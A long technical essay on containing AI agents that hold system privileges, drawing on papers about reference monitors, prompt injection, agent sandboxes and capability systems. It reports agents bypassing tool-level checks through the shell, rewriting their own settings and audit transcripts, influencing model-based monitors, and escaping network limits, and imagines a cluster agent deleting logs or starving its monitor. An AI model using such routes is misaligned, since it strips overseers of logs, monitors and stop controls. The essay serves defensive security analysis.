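# Keeping Enforceable Boundaries When an AI Agent Becomes the Privileged System Layer

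## What the privileged layer does and how AI agents come to hold it

The privileged layer of a computer system allocates resources, schedules work and sets permissions for everything above it. On a single machine this is the kernel, the core of the operating system, sometimes with a hypervisor underneath that divides the machine among several isolated systems. In a data centre it also includes the software that assigns work to machines and issues accounts. AI agents, meaning AI models together with the software that lets them act through tools, now do some of this work. They start and direct other agents, administer servers, and write rules that a kernel uses to share out processor time. Engineers ordinarily contain an untrusted program by relying on the layer beneath it, which is harder when the program is part of that layer.

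### Kernels, processes and privilege

Teaching notes from Harvard define the kernel as the operating system software that runs with full privilege over the machine's resources, and a process as a running program without that privilege. A program is a file on disk, and each run of it is a separate process with its own inputs and memory. Many processes share a machine and any of them may be faulty or malicious, so much of a modern kernel's code exists to stop one process from taking what the kernel has allotted to the others.

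The kernel cannot do this alone, as the Harvard notes show with the example of a program stuck in an endless loop. A processor runs a process's instructions directly, because checking each one with the kernel would be very slow, so a looping process would keep the processor forever. A hardware timer prevents this by interrupting the process at a fixed interval, perhaps every millisecond, so that the kernel can run something else. But a process that could adjust the timer could set it to go off once a year, so only the kernel can be allowed to configure it. Since the kernel and the processes are all software, the processor itself has to distinguish them, which is why fair scheduling requires privilege levels in hardware.

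Arpaci-Dusseau's textbook chapter *Mechanism* describes two such levels. In user mode, a program has limited access to the hardware; in kernel mode, the operating system has full access. A process makes a system call when it wants to open a file, start another process or obtain more memory. A special instruction then switches the processor into kernel mode and jumps to code whose location the kernel fixed in advance, so the process can't choose which code runs. Many processors have more than two levels. On the x86 chips in most servers, the levels are called rings, and ring 0 is the most privileged. Arm calls its levels exception levels. In its Armv8-A design, a register that software can access only from the highest level controls floating-point arithmetic for all levels.

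Memory works on the same principle. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) summarises how each process has a private range of addresses, divided into pages of typically four kilobytes, and how a page table records where each page lies in physical memory. A process cannot address another process's memory because its own table has no entry that leads there. The kernel fills in the tables. It also records which process may open which file or device, and checks those records at each request.

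A hypervisor lets one machine run several complete operating systems, each with its own kernel, in separate virtual machines. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the way a hypervisor isolates virtual machines to the way a kernel isolates processes on a server (Chandramouli, 2018). The hypervisor schedules the virtual machines, divides memory among them and decides which disks and network cards each may use. Some devices can read and write memory directly, without going through the processor, so the hypervisor has to control that access too.

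Chandramouli also lists starting, pausing, stopping, migrating and taking snapshots of virtual machines among a hypervisor platform's functions. The management program that carries out these commands runs on top of the hypervisor in an unprivileged processor mode, so whoever directs it can halt or duplicate a virtual machine without executing a privileged instruction. An agent can therefore have plenty of authority over a system while running in the processor's least privileged mode.

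### Why containment rests on this layer

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry includes hardware, firmware and software in its definition. A component belongs to the base if the guarantee depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. The guarantee should still hold if anything outside the base fails or comes under an attacker's control. Security engineers have long tried to keep the base small because people can examine ten thousand lines of code far more thoroughly than ten million.

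The guarantees are confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and code change only as permitted), and availability (the service runs when someone needs it). They do not always depend on the same components. For example, a scheduler, which decides which process runs on the processor, may have no way to read other processes' memory. Secrets can then stay safe if the scheduler fails, but availability is no longer guaranteed because the scheduler can leave a process waiting indefinitely.

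A sandbox, which encloses a program that its operator does not trust, offers all three to the world outside it. According to gVisor, an open-source project that isolates untrusted code, the two most common ways to build a sandbox are with virtual machines and with features of the Linux kernel. Containers are packages of software that share a single kernel. Google Cloud says the kernel limits what each container can see and how much it can use, but these limits do not cover every resource, and a malicious program can still directly attack a large part of the kernel.

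A sandbox's boundaries consist of entries in tables that a kernel or hypervisor keeps, and of the code that checks them. They hold only if whoever allocates resources and grants permissions maintains them. An administrator who raises a container's memory limit, or gives it access to a directory on the host, is using a right to change those boundaries. An agent with that same right has little need to "escape", since it decides where the boundaries are. Even for a program without that right, gVisor's *Security Model* warns that a sandbox does not replace a secure architecture, because an attacker doesn't need to gain privileges inside a container if a vulnerable service on the host is reachable over the network.

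### Three positions

"Privileged agent" can describe three quite different arrangements, and a safeguard that works for one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar kind of agent acts as its user. A developer starts a coding agent on a laptop, and the agent reads files, runs commands and launches sub-agents to handle parts of the task. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) describes the default arrangement, in which the system's instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model that cannot reliably tell them apart, and whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. The "ring 0" in the title is a figure of speech. The processor still runs the agent in user mode, and the kernel still limits it to that user's rights, so it cannot open another person's files on the same machine. But the agent has no internal divisions, so the part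 that reads a stranger's web page has the same rights as the part that deletes files.

An agent can also act as an administrator, with an account that governs servers or a company's cloud services. It can then control other people's programs and the boundaries between them, and in many cases it can grant permissions. Employers are quickly handing this kind of work to agents. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said that AI now takes decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent carry out a security investigation or change a production environment (the live systems that customers use) with nobody checking the work, though this does not show that they already do. While 84% of respondents said they had visibility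 in general, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The answers are self-reported, but this gap suggests that many respondents who feel informed could not reconstruct what an agent had done.

Finally, an agent can write policy that runs inside the kernel, such as the rule that picks which process runs next. Engineers separate policy, the choice of what should happen, from mechanism, the code that makes it happen and limits it. The agent may have no account on the machine and no way to open a file. It influences the machine through the policy, which the kernel keeps applying many times a second, long after the agent has finished. A bad rule can starve a process of processor time, and how much more harm it can do depends on the mechanism around it.

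The positions also overlap. A developer's laptop often holds the credentials for the company's servers, so an agent that acts as that developer becomes an administrator of those servers too, even though nobody chose to give it that role.

### The agent as an operating system

Li and colleagues go further than calling agents over-privileged. For the purposes of security analysis, they argue, some agents *are* operating systems, and they give three criteria:

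- Resource multiplexing: the agent shares the host's processes, files, network connections and memory among several activities at once, such as the main task, sub-agents and background jobs.
- Mediated access: these activities reach outside resources only through a fixed interface that the agent controls, namely the tool call, which plays the part of the system call.
- Persistent state: the agent keeps notes, settings or schedules that outlast a session and shape later ones.

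A chatbot meets none of the three, and a program that calls tools but remembers nothing meets only the second. Modern coding agents meet all three, and Li and colleagues trace how they came to do so within about three years. A language model by itself only maps a sequence of text to probabilities for what comes next. Developers first put it in a loop where the result of each action informed the choice of the next, making the model a kind of scheduler. They then gave it a standard set of operations to call, followed by files and notes that survive the session, and later installable extensions, timed jobs, and checkpoints from which a session can resume.

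To check that this describes the field and not just one product, Li and colleagues examined three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and two open platforms (OpenHands and AutoGPT) for thirteen functions typical of an operating system. Every product has every function, at least in part. All five have a full action loop, a tool interface, persistent memory, installable extensions, network access and some form of sandbox on the host. Support for messages between agents is less consistent, and AutoGPT offers file access, shell commands and sub-agents only partially or outside its default setup.

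The survey records which functions exist, but not how well they are protected. In the same paper, Li and colleagues report a much worse picture for protection. Of the 116 operating-system mechanisms they looked for in agents, 65 had no counterpart. They attribute the gap to how the two kinds of software developed. Operating systems gained their protections over five decades, one threat at a time, on the assumption that a running program may be hostile, whereas agent developers treated the model as a cooperative component.

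Agents meet the second criterion, mediating access, least clearly of the three. A kernel mediates access more strongly than an agent does, because a process cannot reach the disk any other way. Once an agent starts an ordinary program through the shell, that program makes its system calls to the real kernel, and the agent may not see them. Agents therefore seem to occupy the position of an operating system without the same control over access. This weakens security, because an agent's sub-agents and extensions depend on a mediator that can be bypassed.

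### Operating systems for agents

Other work instead treats the agent as an application that needs a better system underneath. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem with agent frameworks that let each agent call the language model directly. One agent can flood the model with requests while others wait, and when the graphics processor's memory runs out, the request fails and the agent tries again. AIOS adds a layer between the agents and the model that breaks each request into calls, queues them, and serves them either in order of arrival or in turns. To make turns possible, it can save a half-finished answer and resume it later. It also moves an agent's history to disk when memory fills up, and an access manager verifies an agent's rights before an operation goes ahead. Agents ran up to 2.1 times faster, but this is not evidence of how well the layer handles hostile agents.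 Mei and colleagues call the layer a kernel, though it relies on the ordinary kernel to reach the hardware.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) emphasizes security. It separates reasoning, policy and execution, and treats all model output as a proposal. Deterministic code (code that always gives the same output for the same input) checks each proposal against policy, refuses unclear cases, carries out what it has approved and writes the record. The trusted computing base includes the policy engine, sandbox controls and audit system, but not the model. A later draft, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), divides the system into a governing plane and a plane that coordinates running work, with Linux and containers outside both. It also forbids an agent that delegates a task from passing on more authority than it has. Both architectures exist only on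 paper, and the later draft makes no claims about measured performance.

Despite its similar name, AgentOS differs in that the new layer itself has to infer what people mean. In *AgentOS*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a personal computer without a desktop, on which an "Agent Kernel" interprets spoken or written requests, splits them into tasks and sends those to the conventional kernel beneath it. A filter inside the Agent Kernel, intended to catch malicious instructions, also has to infer meaning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a misread request to tidy a workspace could delete project files, and they ask for strict sandboxes and the ability to roll changes back. *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023) had already made the language model itself the kernel, with duties including planning and choosing tools.

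These designs differ in whether the trusted computing base includes a model's judgement. AOS excludes it, while AgentOS includes it and tries to limit the damage. Lin and colleagues, who survey this literature, favour separating a probabilistic plane for what the model can compute from a deterministic plane for control. That rule is sound for a new system, but Li and colleagues describe agents that are already installed, most of which have no deterministic layer beneath them. An agent that administers a cluster may well configure that layer itself.

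### A cluster run by an agent

Consider a company that runs its booking service on a cluster, a group of machines that software manages as one pool. An AI agent administers it. The agent decides which machine runs which program, sets limits on processor time and memory, restarts what has failed, and issues permissions to programs and staff. Four other things matter in this cluster:

- An ordinary workload, the booking service itself, which handles customers' names and card details.
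- A monitor, a program that watches what the agent does and alerts a person when something looks wrong.
- An audit log, the record of the agent's actions that investigators would turn to afterwards.
- A stop control, with which an operator can halt the agent and withdraw its rights.

Suppose the company runs these as programs on the same cluster, which is the most convenient setup. Each then depends on resources the agent allocates. The monitor needs processor time, the log needs disk space and a rule about who may alter it, and the stop control needs a working network path and an account that outranks the agent's. These can fail even if the agent isn't malicious. Sharma and Shah point out that an innocent request such as "investigate the failed deployment" can lead to file reads, new processes, network connections, the use of credentials and configuration changes. While handling such a request,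 an agent might delete old logs because the disk is full, or reduce the monitor's memory because memory is short and the monitor seems the least useful program. An agent that had followed a planted instruction, or that had aims of its own, could do the same things through the same interface, and the commands would look alike.

Of the three guarantees, confidentiality matters most for the booking service, integrity for the log, and availability for the stop control, which may be used only once but has to work at that moment. Which of the four parts would still work if the agent made a mistake, and which would still work if the agent turned against them?

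## When a boundary counts as enforced

The company with the booking cluster could protect its audit log by writing "never alter the audit log" into the instructions the agent receives at the start of each session, or by keeping the log in storage that the agent's account can't write to. With either method, the log might be intact after a year in which the agent never tried to change it. But if the agent does try, whether through a mistake, a planted instruction or an aim of its own, only the storage restriction will block the write, because the instruction depends on the agent following it.

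### Anderson's three criteria

Security engineers have had a test for this difference for more than fifty years. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set it out for the US Air Force. It applies to the reference monitor, the mechanism that checks each attempt to use a resource and then allows or refuses it. As Li and colleagues restate the test, a reference monitor has to be:

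- non-bypassable, so that it checks every relevant access;
- tamper-proof, so that whatever it governs cannot modify it;
- verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for people to show that it is correct.

Engineers also call the non-bypassable property complete mediation. Each property can fail while the others hold. Suppose the log's storage blocks every direct write from the agent. If the agent can still replace the log by restoring an old backup of the whole disk, mediation is incomplete. If the agent's account can edit the storage's permission list, the check is not tamper-proof. And if the storage software has millions of lines of code, nobody can be confident that it has either property, even if it has worked well so far.

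*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats the model as untrusted and makes no assumption about how it behaves. It treats the reference monitor, the policy the monitor applies and the operating system beneath the monitor as trusted. The monitor may consist of several parts, such as a proxy for network traffic and a gateway for tool calls, as long as together they check every security-relevant action before it happens. A blocked attempt does not count as a violation. The monitor applies the same check whether an agent is mistaken or hostile, so the agent's boundaries can be discussed without first determining its intent.

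### Instructions, filters and models as monitors

Li and colleagues graded eleven kinds of agent defence against the three criteria. Rules in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) fail all three. The model can bypass the rules because it may not follow them. Text in a web page or file can override them because the model reads it in the same input as the rules, a problem engineers call prompt injection. The rules also can't be verified, because their effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can establish by inspection. Training a model to rank its developer's instructions above other text earns a partial mark for resisting bypass but still fails on tampering and verification.

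Mechanisms outside the model do better. All seven they graded pass on bypass and tampering, and three also pass on verification: a language for stating constraints at run time, a formal policy engine, and a sandbox on the host. These marks are generous, because "verifiable" here means that someone can check the policy in advance, whereas Anderson's criterion covers the whole mechanism, including a kernel that may be far too large to prove correct. The marks also apply to a mechanism that covers every path, but many deployed checks in their experiments covered only one.

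A filter is a program that searches text or commands for forbidden patterns. It runs outside the model, so no wording in the model's input can switch it off, but it catches only the forms its author thought of. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, whose security audit caught a dangerous function call in one layout and missed every other valid way of writing it. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks actions nobody foresaw, but somebody has to understand everything on the list. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but let a network diagnostic run without approval even though it could also send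 data out.

Some products now use a model as a monitor because it can judge what an action means, not just how it is written. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why such a monitor gives no firm guarantee. If it correctly refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If its errors were independent, an attacker who made a hundred forbidden attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who can search for inputs that mislead the monitor will do better than that. No one can prove such a monitor correct either, because there is no exact statement of which actions it should allow in which circumstances.

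Li and colleagues tested two of these monitors, one in Claude Code and one in OpenAI's Codex CLI. When the model behind a monitor gave a malformed or empty reply, or none at all, the monitor blocked the action in all ten combinations, though only after one to three minutes of retries. Both monitors also approved enough harmless actions to be usable. Codex CLI's approved all 30, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. The exception was an action on a harmless test file, which the monitor classed as irreversible destruction while advising the agent that it could try another tool.

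Both monitors, however, read the agent-written text of the action they judge. Codex CLI's monitor also reads the agent's justification, and the product stores the verdict in a file that the agent can change. The researchers did not try to get a harmful action approved, so they have shown that the agent can influence the monitoring process, but not how often this would lead to a wrong decision.

### Rules that only their subject keeps

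The case against relying on instructions does not depend on any figure for how often models disobey. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People set a boundary for the cases in which the party it governs would otherwise cross it.
2. A rule that exists only in a model's input can affect the world only by changing what the model outputs.
3. When the model outputs the forbidden action anyway, the rule has already had whatever effect it was going to have, and nothing else stands between the output and the action.
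4. So the rule gives no protection in exactly the cases for which people set the boundary.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which is not always true. Every model runs inside a harness, the ordinary program that carries out its tool calls. If the harness also reads the rule and blocks calls that break it, the rule has an effect that does not pass through the model, and the harness is enforcing it.

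Many useful rules only make bad outcomes rarer, and instructions to a model often work this way. This is a fair objection to premise 1, but the argument is only that such rules provide no guarantee, which leaves open how much they help in ordinary use. A well-trained model might even violate a boundary less often than a badly written monitor misses a violation. But that comparison is measured on particular inputs, and an attacker can choose others.

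Kernels still count as enforcers under this argument, even though no higher authority ensures that they follow their own code, because they can meet the criteria for tampering and verification. The processes a kernel governs cannot rewrite it, and if it is small enough, people can examine the code and establish what it will do with any request. The chain of enforcers can therefore end at a component that people have checked. A model could fill that place if someone could show that it always applies the policy correctly, but no one currently knows how to do that.

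The argument also applies to limits written in code, if the agent can edit them. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI could each write to their own settings file in "bypass" mode, in which the agent acts without the usual approvals. Gemini CLI could also do so in its more restricted file-editing mode. They did not test whether the products would adopt the changes. The argument also covers the booking cluster's quotas and access lists, which its agent is allowed to change.

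### A map of 116 mechanisms

Li and colleagues looked in agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, grouped into 19 subsystems such as processes, files, networking and time. They searched product documentation, source code and research from 2022 to 2026, and gave each mechanism one of four main verdicts.

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | Works essentially as in an operating system, so known defences carry over | Reading a file |
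| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another path avoids | A limit on file locations that applies to one tool |
| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | 14 | Exists but behaves differently, so the usual reasoning fails | Resuming a session, which restores its text and not its running state |

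The four counts add up to 116. That total includes nine problems also labelled "novel" because they have no operating-system equivalent. One example is the exhaustion of tokens, the units in which providers meter a model's use, which uses up computing capacity and money at once. Of the nine, six count as missing, two as mutated and one as degraded.

Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over, seven provide functions and four provide protection: hooks (code that intercepts tool calls), separate address spaces, virtual machines and sandboxes. All four operate at the boundary between the agent and its host. Inside the agent, the largest gaps are in resource accounting, where all six mechanisms are missing, and in files, where nine of 12 are. Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous rating because the system looks protected.

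The figure of 65 counts textbook entries, not separate gaps, and at least five of the missing entries only refer to another entry in the map. For example, control groups, the Linux feature that limits the resources a set of processes can use, appear under both isolation and resource accounting. Some absences also matter little if the host makes up for them. A container can cap the whole agent's memory even when the agent cannot cap a single task's. But the host cannot separate the agent's own activities from each other, because from outside they all look like one program with one user's rights.

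Working from textbooks revealed a gap that lists of known attacks had missed. An operating system has a clock that ordinary programs can read but not set, whereas an agent learns the date from text in its prompt or in a tool's reply. In tests, a false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents could get the time from the machine. But they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. A rule such as "no changes before the freeze ends" is only as reliable as the source of the date, unless the harness supplies the time and applies the rule itself.

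### Thirteen experiments on coding agents

Documentation often doesn't make clear whether code or prompt text enforces a boundary, so Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on the same three coding agents. Each run started in a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the product's own tool calls, which shows whether the harness blocks an action whatever the model decides. In others, a real model chose what to do, usually five times per condition. The researchers judged outcomes by the container's state rather than the agent's account, and counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action.

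Each check covered only an individual tool. In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project folder, but its shell, which runs arbitrary commands, wrote to the same place. In five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file outside the folder every time, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Nobody had planted an instruction or tried to deceive the model, which simply used the tool that let it complete its task. In their stricter modes, Codex CLI enforced the boundary with a kernel sandbox, and Claude Code did so by asking the user for approval.

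Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which machine they are contacting, but in all three products the shell could reach an internal machine without a check. Codex CLI's agent did so in all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI's did so in one, and Claude Code's never tried. All three used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the prompts and tools around it. No check would have stopped Claude Code's agent, and it might try on a different task.

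The obvious remedy is to put the check where all the paths meet. For example, a network policy on the whole process covers both the shell and the fetching tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which takes this approach for agents that operate a web browser. It applies its policy to web requests, because anything the agent does to a website has to go through one. A policy about clicks and keystrokes would make little sense, since one click can mean almost anything. Finding such a point is harder for an agent that also has a shell, several cloud services and a desktop. The kernel can check that a process is writing to a file, but it has no information about why. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "semantic gap" for this problem, in which the policy depends on an action's purpose but the only place that covers every path handles just bytes.

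Delegation did not reduce authority either. Li and colleagues found that in all 45 runs, across three products and three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project's folder exactly when its parent could. This would satisfy the rule in Sharma and Shah's design that no agent may pass on more authority than it has. That rule prevents escalation, but it does not provide least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the rights its task requires. A sub-agent that only needs to summarise a document still receives all of its parent's authority.

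Each product keeps a transcript that serves as its audit log, but nothing independent of the agent writes it. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their transcripts, and only an unrelated command filter stopped Gemini CLI from doing the same. When a session resumes, all three check a stored record's format but not its origin, so in all 24 runs they loaded a forged record as though the user had written it. An investigator therefore sees whatever the agent last left in the transcript, and a resumed agent may act on instructions that no user gave.

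Stopping a task was unreliable too. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running because the task's identifier referred to a wrapper around it. Codex CLI stopped only the intended process, while Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. A false report of success is worse for an operator than a missing tool, because it gives them a reason to stop checking. Building logs and stop controls that the agent cannot affect is a separate problem, but these results rule out using the agent's own logs and controls.

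In several tests a check was missing and no harm followed. In all three products, a program could overwrite someone else's recent edit by at least one route, but the edit survived in 99 of 99 valid runs with a real model because the agent reread the file or appended to it. Any process could also read secrets such as access keys from another process run by the same user. When researchers asked for such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's masked it every time. Rereading files and masking secrets are useful behaviours, but they depend on the model and the circumstances, so a user who changes the model can't count on keeping them.

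Of the 25 mechanisms, 16 matched the earlier analysis and seven needed a more precise description. The verdict on the other two changed from missing to degraded because they exist but do not work reliably. These two are the identifiers that products give to tasks and the labels that mark which agent sent a message.

The results are limited to one model, gpt-6.1-sol, and to particular versions of three products running unattended. Five runs without an exception are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. Li and colleagues do not report how often attacks succeeded. Most importantly, 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' analysis alone, without experiments or published measurements. If those verdicts changed at the same rate as the tested ones, about seven more would change and half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. However, the tested mechanisms were not a random sample.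 The researchers favoured those that documentation could not settle, so the untested verdicts may be more stable than this estimate suggests, though nobody has checked.

### Four personal assistants

Pirch and colleagues reached similar conclusions about a different kind of agent, OpenClaw-style assistants that run on a person's own computer, handle email, calendars and files, and accept add-ons called skills from strangers. In their version of the analogy, the model is the untrusted user and the program around it is the kernel. They tested OpenClaw; IronClaw, a rewrite that makes security a main goal; Nanobot, whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container.

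The researchers tried sixteen attacks, in which the attacker could send the assistant messages or supply a skill but had no direct access to the machine. Each assistant ran in a virtual machine that they reset before every test, and a monitor in the kernel watched for the forbidden effect. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each product.

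| What the attack tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and new code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing of the host and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and network access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
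| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The contrast between the sandboxing and separation rows is more informative than the totals. Every product with a sandbox stopped most or all of the attacks on the host, and the two exceptions came from small mistakes in how IronClaw and NemoClaw had applied theirs. The same sandboxes did little to keep one user's data from another user. NemoClaw's sandbox encloses the entire assistant, but all five attacks on separation succeeded because the attacker and the victim were both talking to the assistant inside it. None of the four products stopped one user from obtaining another's data, or stopped the assistant from messaging people it had no reason to contact. These results support Li and colleagues' claim that current defences protect the agent's boundary but not its interior,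 and they add experimental evidence to a map that relies largely on analysis.

The researchers used recommended settings, so an expert could probably do better. Nanobot's perfect sandboxing score depends on a feature that is off by default, which they turned on because its documentation recommends it.

### Would a more robust model be enough?

If prompt injection and bad judgement are the problem, better models might solve it without any new boundary, and the assistants provide some evidence for this. Pirch and colleagues ran their main tests with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, then repeated the OpenClaw and IronClaw tests with other models. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from sixteen to five, though its protections had not changed. They conclude that the choice of model has little effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That fits IronClaw, where the count only fell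 from seven to six, but it understates the improvement for OpenClaw, which had less protection to begin with. Since they did not adapt most of the attacks to the new model, a determined attacker would probably succeed with more than five.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that model-level defences can reduce attacks considerably and that system-level controls take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness. It still argues against making the model the only boundary. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model may misinterpret what they permit. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs, and even a model that always gives the same output for the same input may do something forbidden when an attacker alters the input slightly. Adding a second model as a guard provides limited extra protection, because attackers have optimised inputs against the model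 and the guard separately and then got past both together.

This reply is convincing about attackers, but it has a gap, which the paper acknowledges. A reference monitor needs an exact policy, and nobody yet has a reliable way to turn "do not share anything sensitive" into one. For rules of that kind, a model's judgement may be the best thing available, and the paper supports having models interpret and plan while separate mechanisms authorise each protected action. But the rules that matter most for oversight are much simpler. Enforcing "the agent cannot write to the audit log" or "the agent cannot disable the stop control" doesn't require interpreting anyone's intentions, so a company that relies on a model's good behaviour for those rules accepts a risk it could have avoided.

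### Can any container hold a capable model?

The opposite worry is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it, so containment only delays its escape. Events in 2026 gave this worry some support, especially an incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI got around network restrictions and into outside systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident does not show that containment fails in general, because mediation was incomplete. The protections covered direct connections but not those that a shared service could make on an agent's behalf.

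That is a fair reading of the incident, but it proves less than it seems to. Almost any escape will have violated complete mediation or a related principle, because those principles describe what it means for a container to hold. Saying that a correct container holds is therefore close to true by definition. The disagreement is over whether people can build a correct container that still lets the agent do useful work, and the paper concedes that this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

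The paper does establish that explicit policies can improve in a way that models cannot. People can read a rule and use it to explain a refusal, and they can check the rule and the monitor against a specification instead of waiting for attacks. Restrictions also accumulate. If engineers remove an action from the permitted set and change nothing else, everything the policy excluded before stays excluded. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because a model that learns to refuse one thing may become less reliable about another. So even if no container is perfect, engineers can fix a flaw in one this way without weakening its other restrictions.

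Capability still matters, because the model may attack the monitor itself. The paper therefore requires every interface the model can reach to withstand hostile use, just as a kernel must withstand any system call from a malicious process. An ordinary sandboxed agent can reach only a few such interfaces, but the booking cluster's agent administers the proxies, storage and access lists that would confine it. The reply applies to that agent only if the company removes the agent's control over those components.

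## Capability systems and the confinement of a program

A check outside the agent stops only actions the agent has no right to take, so the more rights the agent has, the less the check can stop. In Li and colleagues' tests, every sub-agent could write wherever its parent could, as one would expect when both run under the same user account and the operating system assigns rights by account. Capability systems instead assign rights to each running program, and a new program starts with only the rights its creator gives it.

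### Capabilities and access lists

A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it in certain ways. The resource is usually a file, a device or another program, though some kernels also issue capabilities for memory and processor time. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for a supervisor (roughly what we now call a kernel) that would let many programs share one computer. In their design, each capability contains a pointer to an object and the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. The supervisor keeps a list of capabilities for each computation, and a program refers to a capability by its position in that list. A program can't forge a capability, because any position it makes up contains either a capability it already has or nothing.

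An access-control list sits with the resource and records which users may do what with it. Most file systems work this way. Textbooks often treat the two methods as equivalent by drawing a grid with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access list is then a column of the grid and a capability list is a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, object that the grid shows who has access at one moment but not how access can change. They point out several practical differences:

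- Under an access list, a program refers to a resource by a name that carries no rights, and the system looks up the rights separately. A capability is both the name and the right.
- An access list has to name the parties it admits, so administrators list things that rarely change, such as user accounts. A capability system can treat every running program as a separate holder, even if programs come and go each second.
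- Permission to edit an access list usually covers the whole list for that resource, whereas a program in a capability system manages only the capabilities it holds.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk have since proved in a formal model that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*).

Systems that use access lists usually also rely on ambient authority, meaning that a program's permissions apply to everything it does without the program naming which right it is using. When a Unix program opens a file, it supplies only the file name, and the kernel allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

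The name "POSIX capabilities" is also misleading. On Unix-like systems, these are a fixed set of flags, one of which lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine. None of the flags can grant access to just a single file. A Unix file descriptor, the number a program receives when it opens a file, is much closer to a real capability.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed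 the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some people had good reason to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to change the compiler for each new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

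With capabilities, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the customer passes it another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler. The compiler doesn't need to examine file names because it receives capabilities instead.

An agent that reads untrusted text with its user's full rights is in the same position as the compiler. The author of a web page has no rights on the user's machine, but can name a file or an email address in the page, and the agent may act on it with the user's authority. The operating system then handles the action as an ordinary permitted request, even though the page's author chose the target and the user supplied only the permission.

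Capabilities help an agent less than they helped the compiler, because the compiler's code fixed what each file was for and the customer could change only the target. Text that reaches a model can also change the purpose. Suppose an agent holds one capability for a customer's record and another for sending email. A web page cannot give it a third, but it may lead the agent to combine the two. Miller and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a program with separate rights can still misuse them if it tries each in turn until one works. So capabilities limit what a misled agent can reach, but they do this well only if the agent holds few at a time.

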